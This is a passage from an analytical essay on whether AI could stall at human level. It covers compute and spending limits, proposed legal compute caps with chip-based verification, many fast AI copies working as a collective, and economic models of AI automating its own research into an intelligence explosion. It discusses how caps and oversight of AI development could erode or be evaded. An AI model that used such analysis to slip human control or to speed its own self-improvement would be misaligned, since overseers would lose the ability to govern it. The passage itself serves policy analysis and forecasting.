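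The limit does not seem imminent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that exponential growth in computing power, data and algorithms is technically feasible until around 2030, and that experts disagree about what happens afterwards. An Epoch AI study commissioned by Google DeepMind similarly judged that each obstacle to growth before 2030 could probably be overcome. But growth has already slowed from its peak. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

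The effect of a slowdown in spending depends on where better algorithms come from. If spending stopped growing, chips would still improve 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 62% of the present pace.

But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on computers, so progress in algorithms might slow too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this possibility in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure AI by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In their model, the growth rate of this horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If spending stayed flat, only the 1.5-fold improvement in chips would still increase computing power, and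 AI would advance at about 31% of its present pace. They assume there is no runaway in which AI improves its own software without more computing power. Under OpenAI's projection of its computing power, AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than under the simple trend.

Under these two estimates, the Epoch index would rise by about 9 or 4 points a year instead of 14. Even the lower rate would add more than 40 points in a decade, almost as much as the gain from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2. So if only spending stopped growing, AI would still pass through human level, but slowly. For AI to plateau there, chips and algorithms would also have to stop improving, or each gain in ability would have to require much larger increases in effective compute.

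An AI that could do most office jobs would also earn its owners far more than today's systems do, and they could spend the money on more chips. Genewein and colleagues treat this as the main reason economic limits might not slow progress, though they think the returns are hard to predict. If investors came to believe that extra intelligence was worth little, as Chollet's argument suggests for some tasks, they would stop funding it sooner.

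Access to energy and land depends on politics as well as engineering. In November 2026, voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres, which passed in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Betz (2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) attributes the result to concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. The S&P 500 then fell 4.4% (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Local restrictions can send a data centre to another county or country, so they will probably raise costs and cause delays more than they reduce the total built. Similar restrictions across whole countries could make growth reach its limit sooner.

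### A decision to stop

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a way for governments to hold AI near human level by law. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants to prevent systems that match or exceed the best people on all three. He would allow powerful "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them or stays under guaranteed human control, including general systems at human level. During this human-level period, AI would supply plenty of cognitive labour under close human supervision.

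Aguirre's main tool against superintelligence is a pair of limits on computing. The first would cap the total computing that goes into a model's output, including training, initially at 10^27 arithmetic operations. The second would cap the speed at which a model runs, initially at 10^20 operations per second. Governments could adjust both. Aguirre doubts that limits this high would prevent AI at the level of the best humans, so he would also license the most capable systems and hold their developers strictly liable for harm.

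Others have called for a ban without specifying a limit. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues described a continuing disagreement between people who want to cap the pace of progress and others who warn that a cap would delay advances in medicine and climate science.

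No international agreement in force limits how capable an AI may be or how much computing may go into it. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses and imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with a lot of computing. But Aguirre points out that the Act does not treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, does not prevent anyone from developing it, and exempts military AI. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report large training runs, but the government has since rescinded it. Genewein and colleagues mention international declarations, which set norms, and companies' own policies, some of which allow for a pause if the evidence of safety is too weak.

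### How a fixed cap loses its force

A cap on training compute limits the number of operations used to train a model, but better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same number. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after five years a developer who obeyed a cap of 10^27 operations could train a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10^29, or 243 times as many, when the cap began. The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at a factor of two to six a year.

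| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a fixed cap permits after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times as much | about 1,000 times |
| 3 times | 243 times | about 59,000 times |
| 6 times | about 7,800 times | about 60 million times |

Aguirre accepts this problem. He cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says a cap would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved as quickly.

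Governments could respond by lowering the cap each year. At a threefold yearly gain, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 after five years to keep the same effect. This is below 10^25, the level at which Aguirre would require developers to report training runs, so the reporting threshold would have to fall too. By his figures, about 1,000 of the H100 chips common in early 2025 perform 10^18 operations per second, so at full speed they could reach the lowered cap in about seven weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor much smaller clusters, which have many more owners.

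Cheaper chips make this worse. If computing per dollar also improves 1.5-fold a year, the cost of a given training run falls 4.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold in five years. A run that costs $1 billion when the cap begins would then cost a little over $500,000.

The cap might slow this erosion. If researchers find better algorithms mainly by running large experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, they will find them more slowly under a cap on large runs. But the cap would also have to limit the total computing available for research, since a laboratory could otherwise run thousands of small experiments that each obey it. Efficiency gains measured by reaching an old result with less computing may also not carry over fully to reaching a new one, so the figure of 243 could overstate how far the best models would advance.

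Verification is easier for chips than for software, because software is easy to copy and advanced chips are hard to make. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Aguirre proposes secure hardware in these chips that would let a regulator license a certain amount of computing and withhold permission for more, or restrict which other chips each one can connect to. The regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages. If a reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal can't make the round trip faster than light.

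An agreement could start with only a few countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so an agreement between these two would cover most of it. But the remaining computing power would become more dangerous as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a country with one-fiftieth of the computing power initially needed to train a model could train it less than four years later.

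Competition gives each country a reason to break the agreement or refuse to join it. Genewein and colleagues argue that countries that adopt powerful technologies tend to gain influence over those that refuse them, and that a ban in only one country could drive development elsewhere. Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each conclude independently that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and so would not benefit whoever builds it first. He notes that armies probably could build forces of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers but have chosen not to, without anyone else stopping them. He admits that there are few good examples of major powers being prevented from developing a technology they strongly wanted.

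If a cap fails after several years, AI could also advance past human level more suddenly than it would have without a cap. Chips and algorithms would have improved in the meantime, and the first laboratory to break the rules could use all of those improvements at once. In the threefold case, a developer who returned to the original cap after five years of annual cuts would immediately increase its effective compute 243-fold.

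### Which brakes would last

| Brake | Why it might act near human level | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | People are already near the limit on some tasks | Lasting, on those tasks |
| Shortage of human text | AI may be near human level when the text runs out | Temporary |
| Abstraction barrier | AI learns concepts that people formed | Temporary, but possibly long |
| Evaluation problem | People cannot reliably judge much better work | Temporary, but possibly long |
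| Money, chips and energy | Growth may slow while AI is near human level | Temporary |
| Deliberate halt | Governments choose the level | Dependent on continued enforcement |

The abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem could last longest of the temporary limits, because more computing power alone might not remove them. But there is no known reason why either would be permanent. Humans form new concepts and learn from slow, uncertain results, so a physical system can do both, and AI researchers have a strong incentive to find out how.

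These limits could also reinforce one another. The most promising substitutes for human text and human graders are simulation, self-play and practice in the real world, which all use a lot of computing power. If spending stopped growing around 2030, developers would have less computing power for these methods just when they needed them most. A halt to AI development would also be easier to enforce while the largest training runs were still too expensive for most countries and companies.

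## What many fast copies of a human-level AI could do

If individual AI systems stop improving at human level, they can still do more thinking in total. Their owners can make more copies, run each copy faster and let the copies share what they learn. Whether this produces collective superintelligence depends on how many copies the world can run and how well research can be divided among them.

### Copies, speed and shared memory

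A scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and the next one has to start from the beginning. An AI's owner can copy its memories along with its program, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so every copy starts with everything the original has learned. A laboratory could train one system in protein chemistry, start ten thousand copies when it had work for them, and halt them afterwards without losing anything. Copies of the same network can also pool their experience by averaging the adjustments that learning makes to each one. *Intermediate Superintelligence* adds that human projects often wait for the one person who understands some part of the work, a delay that a team of AIs could avoid by copying that member.

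Running a copy faster speeds up work that can't be divided among many copies. When each step of an argument depends on the last, a thousand copies working side by side take as long as one, but a copy that runs ten times as fast finishes in a tenth of the time. Customers can already buy some extra speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price per token (a word or part of a word). A fast copy therefore costs up to five times as much per hour. At that top speed, a budget for 1,000 ordinary copies pays for 200 fast ones, which together do the work of 500 ordinary copies. The buyer gets each piece of work sooner but only half as much work in total.

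### Ten million researcher-years a year

One million copies that each think ten times as fast as a person would supply ten million researcher-years every year. UNESCO counted just under nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, so these copies would roughly double that workforce. This assumes that each copy is as good as an average researcher, always has something useful to do, and keeps human working hours. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so copies that ran day and night would supply about 44 million researcher-years every year.

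Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence starts at about 100,000 person-years of expert work in a year, a hundredth of what the million copies would supply. At ten times human speed, 10,000 copies of an expert-level AI would supply that much thinking time. But they would still have to coordinate as well as the best human teams, and they could not speed up the experiments that human experts would have spread over ten years.

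A million copies may be a low figure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers a single developer's computers could replace. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ only thousands. The paper allows for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

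The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing than today's systems. If it needed a hundred times as much for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. OpenAI would also have to stop serving customers and use all of this computing for research. The benchmark measures how much text the models wrote, which is a poor guide to how much they would need to write to match a top researcher's work.

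Prices suggest something similar. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output, so a day's output of 500,000 tokens costs $20, and a working year of 250 days costs about $5,000. Ten million researcher-years would cost about $50 billion, not counting the text the model has to read. If the true cost were ten times higher, a researcher-year would cost about $50,000, and ten million of them about $500 billion.

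### How fast the number of copies could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year. They multiply the yearly growth in computing power available for running AI (about 2.5-fold) by the yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability (about tenfold). As evidence for the second figure, they cite the price of matching GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, on a broad test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years.

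Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If AI research effort started out equal to human effort and grew about 25-fold a year, it would be about 24 times human effort after one year and nearly 600 times after two.

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers use all their progress to make models cheaper and none of it to make them more intelligent, which suits a plateau well. They also assume that research keeps the same share of computing. Their weakest assumption is that twice as many copies do twice as much research. The price trend may also overstate how quickly equally able models become cheaper to run, because falling prices partly reflect competition between companies, and a cheap model that matches an older one on a test may not match it at research.

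Genewein and colleagues use a lower figure, estimating that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, even if spending on hardware stops growing. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years.

How quickly copies multiply during a plateau therefore depends on what else has stopped. The table starts with one million copies.

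| What keeps improving | Yearly growth in copies | Copies after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and the supply of computing | 25 times | about 10 trillion |
| Efficiency and chips, with flat spending | 4 times | about 1 billion |
| The supply of computing only | 2.5 times | about 100 million |
| Chips only, with flat spending | 1.5 times | about 8 million |

The first row is better read as a sign that the trend cannot last five years than as a forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow more slowly over a decade, by just over tenfold a year, if AI does not speed up its own development. The gap between the rows shows how much growth depends on efficiency gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these gains to population growth, because without them a fixed stock of computers can run only a fixed number of automated researchers.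 If AI plateaued because algorithms had stopped improving altogether, the number of copies would grow much more slowly than if developers could still reduce the computing power each copy needs.

### Why a collective might pass human level

Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would fall short of superintelligence. They are mainly unsure whether computing power can keep growing long enough to run so many.

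They base this view partly on human organisations, and think that organisations of AIs might work better because their members could exchange information much faster. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, while a human one with 100,000 employees has to rely on layers of managers to pass information up and down, and some of it gets lost.

But human groups gain from the variety of their members as well as the number. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of near-identical AIs would also benefit from variety. They note that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial, with each agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) running the same model under different instructions. Most of these teams' gain comes from doing more things at once.

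### How much research can run in parallel

Doubling the workers, machines and land in a factory town at least doubles its output, because the town can build a second copy of everything, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that most models of AI-driven research do not account for how far this duplication limits the value of extra researchers. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

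His example is a robot factory where engineers are trying to cut the cost of making robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before looking for the next one. A good enough simulation would let them test many changes at the same time, but somebody has to develop it first.

Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". It includes anything that helps researchers divide a problem, work on the parts together and recombine the results. In his model, the scarcer of two things limits research:

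effective research = min(R, P)

R is the amount of research input available, and P is the most that current methods can use at once. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but useful work for only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing.

The outcome depends mostly on how quickly P rises as technology advances. If P keeps up with the supply of researchers, the standard models still hold. If P grows more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates explosively, but later. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

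Suppose a laboratory starts with 1,000 copies of an AI researcher and its methods provide useful work for at most 10,000. If the number of copies grows 25-fold a year, the laboratory reaches this limit in about nine months. If better methods then double the limit every year, the amount of useful research also only doubles every year. Three years after the start, the laboratory could run almost 16 million copies but would have useful work for only about 49,000.

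Trammell gives two reasons for such a ceiling in AI research. Training runs and other experiments contain long chains of computation, which more chips cannot shorten unless the chips are also faster. Researchers also have to make different plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. This coordination should be easier for AIs than for people, because a new copy can start with the same knowledge as its colleagues and read all their records. He therefore expects automation to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once, after which raising it further is an ordinary research problem.

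He still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, and he does not estimate how long the delay might last. Nobody has measured the key parameter. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

### What existing teams show

Some large teams of agents have done very well. In September 2026, dozens of agents completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model did it again. Anthropic reports that its new model took 30 hours, which is about nine times as fast, with at least ten times as many agents. The model and the software around it had also changed, so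 the larger team may account for only part of the speedup.

The team that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was larger still, with about ten thousand agents working at the same time (*Avalon-M1*, 2026). But human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. They never tried using just one agent, so we cannot tell how much the large number of agents helped.

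Tests with tighter controls find diminishing returns. *Avalon-M1* cites a trial in which teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked on tasks for 24 hours. Larger teams scored higher, but each added agent helped less. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents made each one more efficient until the coordination overhead grew too large. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that coordination helps less when a single agent is already good at the task, and that errors spread further in teams without a central check. These teams are tiny compared with a million copies, and people are still learning how to organise them. In Trammell's terms, the tests measure the ceiling in 2025 and 2026, but provide little evidence of how fast it will rise.

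The kind of task matters at least as much as the size of the team. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, exchanging clear requests and answers, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no obvious boss.

Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the same research, describes a team of 45 agents that shared a forum and found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much text. Much of the difference arose because the team chose to search more code. In the code that both groups searched, each flaw took about the same effort to find. Each method found flaws that the other missed, and only 12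 appeared on both lists.

### A million copies of the same mind

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a hundred copies rely on the same false assumption to answer a question, their agreement provides little more evidence than a single answer. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. This number keeps growing with team size in some teams but reaches a fixed limit in others.

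A standard formula from statistics shows how a ceiling can arise. If the errors of N copies have an average correlation of k, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)k)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent ones, and a million copies are worth ten. The formula applies to copies that answer the same question. Copies that each read a different paper or test a different part of a design can all contribute, whatever their shared blind spots.

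Sameness also hurts groups whose members know different things. 冷眸 reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, each agent held part of the information needed to choose the best option. The most successful groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. Pooling the information in one memory would avoid this problem if one system could take it all in.

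Trammell suggests that even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks the sameness of today's AIs severely limits them, but he expects this limitation to shrink because people can alter neural networks far more freely than brains. AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones. This might require only training the AIs differently, without making them more intelligent, so it could happen while AI remains at human level.

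### Problems that need one insight

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a game against "the World". Four world-class players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show that greater ability can outweigh a huge advantage in numbers. But voting is a crude way to combine people's efforts, and a better-organised team might have done better.

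*Intermediate Superintelligence* gives a similar example from science, contrasting Einstein's two theories of relativity. Experiments had already pointed towards special relativity, so somebody else would probably have found it soon. No observation of the time required general relativity, so without Einstein it might have come much later.

More copies help with such a problem if each has some small chance of solving it. If one researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right idea in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million independent researchers will find it. If the idea is beyond every copy, a million have no better chance than one. Copies that think alike tend to miss the same ideas, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent researchers would. Somebody must also recognise the right idea among a million proposals. Software can check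 a mathematical proof, but testing a new theory of gravity requires observations.

The level at which AI plateaus therefore matters as well as the number of copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. If AI plateaued at the level of the best scientists, a company could run many copies of a researcher as capable as Einstein, but if it plateaued at the level of the median adult, even a million copies would be unable to understand his papers.

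### Which plateaus remain

Individual AIs could stay at human level however many copies were running, but their total ability would level off only if something stopped the number of useful copies from growing.

High running costs could hold down total ability for a few years. If the first human-level systems were so expensive that the world could run only 10,000 of them, and the cost then fell fourfold a year, the same budget would pay for ten million after five years. Total ability could stay level for a decade only if progress in efficiency also stopped or Trammell's ceiling rose very slowly.

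The abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem would hold teams back on only some problems. Millions of copies could prove theorems, write software and search for drug candidates at a superhuman rate and still lack a new fundamental concept, or a reliable way to choose between two research programmes. Extra copies would add almost nothing on problems where chance limits progress.

A law meant to prevent collective superintelligence would have to limit the number of AI copies as well as their quality. If it capped only training or the speed of a single model, a company could still run millions of permitted systems as one team, unless regulators counted the team as a single system. Governments would need to limit the total computing power that any one project could use to run AI. That would also limit the cheap scientific labour that makes a human-level period attractive.

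## Whether AI that does AI research moves past human level

A company with millions of human-level AI researchers would put many of them to work on AI itself. If they made AI more intelligent, they would end the plateau. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow once machines could design better machines. Economists have since worked out the conditions under which this feedback loop would speed up or fade, but they have only rough estimates of which would happen.

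### How the loop works

Some of the research that AI systems do improves AI software, which includes the algorithms, the training data and the code that runs the models. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and these do more research. Hardware can improve through a similar loop, but factories take years to build. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately.

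Engineers have long used computers to design faster computers, but people did much of the work, so each generation of machines sped up only part of it. AI might take over nearly all the work of improving AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seventy years to grow that much.

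### When the loop speeds up

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let R be research effort. Economists often model the growth of a technology like this:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time A doubles.

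While people do the research, R depends on how many of them the company hires. Under full automation, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

where k is another constant. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β, so the loop speeds up when r is above 1. In a field where research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. An r of 1.4 means that doubling the AI workforce eventually yields 1.4 further doublings of the workforce, which is more than enough to keep up the pace.

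In all three cases in the table, software efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months, a recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use. The first case has λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and the last has λ = 0.7 and β = 1.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10 months |
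| Ninth | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 24 months |
| Total for all nine | 17 months | 41 months | 107 months |

In the first case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the formula fits infinitely many of them into about 19 months. That is impossible, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computers have physical limits. Training time may slow the doublings much earlier, since the ninth takes about two weeks and a large training run now lasts three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting shorter as AI improves. Companies can also improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch.

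In the last case, progress slows but does not stop, and after ten years software would still be roughly 700 times as efficient as at the start. An r below 1 therefore rules out an intelligence explosion, but it would not keep AI at human level unless something else also limited progress.

### What the data say about r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. They compared its growth with the growth of training efficiency, which rises as models need less computing to reach the same performance. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all in the range where progress would accelerate.

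These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also lists a separate estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get the first column of the table. They calculate that after about 17 months of full automation, software would be improving ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This calculation assumes that r stays as high as it is now and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, slows progress. It also leaves out any jump in pace when millions of AI researchers first take over from thousands of people.

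The 17-month estimate depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate one another's work. If we halve both λ and β, r is still 1.39, but progress takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast. With more duplication, it could take even longer. So even if the estimates of r are right, the speed of the acceleration is still quite uncertain.

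These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, and some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of computing in large training runs but much less in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

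Counting authors also causes errors, because language-model researchers borrow ideas from neighbouring fields. If those fields grew more slowly, the count overstates how fast the relevant research effort grew, and the estimate of r is too low. Ho and Whitfill themselves think the debate rests on unreliable data and that experiments are now the best way to improve it.

### Smarter AI or cheaper AI

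The loop can expand the research workforce in two ways. If software reduces the compute needed to run a model, the company gets more researchers of the same ability. If it reduces the compute needed for training, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips, and one very capable researcher may be worth many ordinary ones, though nobody knows how many. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The existing estimates of r measure training efficiency, but the number of copies a company can run depends on how much compute each copy uses.

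Whether a plateau lasts depends partly on how companies use gains in software efficiency. Nine doublings make software 512 times as efficient. A company could use that gain to run 512 times as many human-level researchers, none more intelligent than before, or to train a model that would previously have needed 512 times as much computing. Only the second use could take an individual system past human level.

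In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli separates the effects of AI's capability and efficiency. He divides AI research into many tasks, all of them needed. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can do. He holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed and asks when progress would keep accelerating.

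AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly but then has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks, and total research soon stops rising.

Tadepalli gives each a separate r, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. For efficiency, he estimates that the computing needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

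To estimate capability returns, he starts from the time horizon of the best models, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people still had to do half of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and another to 8%. He gets returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

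He then varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, and progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. His firmer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove almost half the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, but published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

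Capability in this model covers only tasks that people can already do. An AI that did all of them as well as a person would get the highest possible score while still being at human level. The explosion he describes could therefore come entirely from cheaper and more numerous human-level researchers. He acknowledges that the model includes AI with better research judgement than the best people only as a gain in efficiency, and that it leaves out computing power for experiments.

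Individual systems could thus stay at human level through the explosion, but a rapidly growing workforce would be looking for ways to make them more intelligent. For the plateau to last, the abstraction barrier, the evaluation problem or a law would have to withstand all of that effort. A government that wanted to prevent the explosion might do better to limit efficiency than capability. On Tadepalli's central estimate, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough, though its uncertainty is many times larger than that.

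### Getting better at what can be measured

Automated researchers need a way to tell whether a new model is better than the old one. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this requirement will keep them from producing general superintelligence inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

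Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they have practised, and that practice requires data AI companies mostly don't have. Programmers left behind their programs, but negotiators and chief executives left mainly descriptions and advice. He says training on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also says Claude can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion without playing it well. Making AI systems learn more from each example would not help with skills for which there are no examples.

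Reed also does not expect simulation to fill the gap. To simulate a market, researchers would have to know what customers want, and often nobody knows until customers choose. Automatic tests can mislead even in programming. He points to evidence that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that pass a standard benchmark. An isolated laboratory could see its model's scores rise for a year and then find that the model did poorly outside the laboratory.

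The obvious reply is that people enter unfamiliar jobs without much data and learn as they go. Automated researchers might invent a learning method that lets AI do the same, so that it could learn any job within hours of being deployed. Reed answers that the researchers could not tell which of two such methods was better without testing them on a varied set of real problems. That seems too strong, because games, mathematics, programming and records of past experiments already offer varied problems, and a method that learned quickly on all of them would probably learn some other things quickly too. It is unclear how much of this ability would carry over to other work, and Reed is right that companies have shown little evidence that it does.

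His argument also gives little reason to doubt the loop itself, because AI research is one of the easier kinds of work to measure. Researchers can see within hours or days whether a change makes a small model train faster. AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research while weaker abilities, such as management or diplomacy, kept it on the plateau. Reed expects AI to gain the remaining skills as companies use it across the economy and collect data from that use. They are already doing this on a large scale, so his argument supports a delay of some years better than a halt.

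### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth in intelligence to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. A single slow step can hold up the whole process. Energy, materials and the laws of physics set limits. And intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

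Thorstad also thinks the existing arguments are weak. Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a small difference in ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show whether returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. As an example of how extrapolating from past growth can fail, he cites a 1960 model that fitted the growth of the world's population up to then and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

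The estimates of r address part of this, because they rest on years of data from several fields and already account, through β, for ideas becoming harder to find. That difficulty slows the loop only if it grows faster than the research workforce. But Thorstad's warning about extrapolation still applies, because economists have mostly tested these formulas on technologies that grew by a few percent a year, and nobody has observed r over the range that an explosion would cover.

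A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes the same point about intelligence and computing power, using chess as its example. Over more than thirty years, the ratings of chess programs rose linearly, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, the post argues, machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

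However, a straight line on one scale can be a steep curve on another. In the chess rating system, a player who is 100 points ahead has a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

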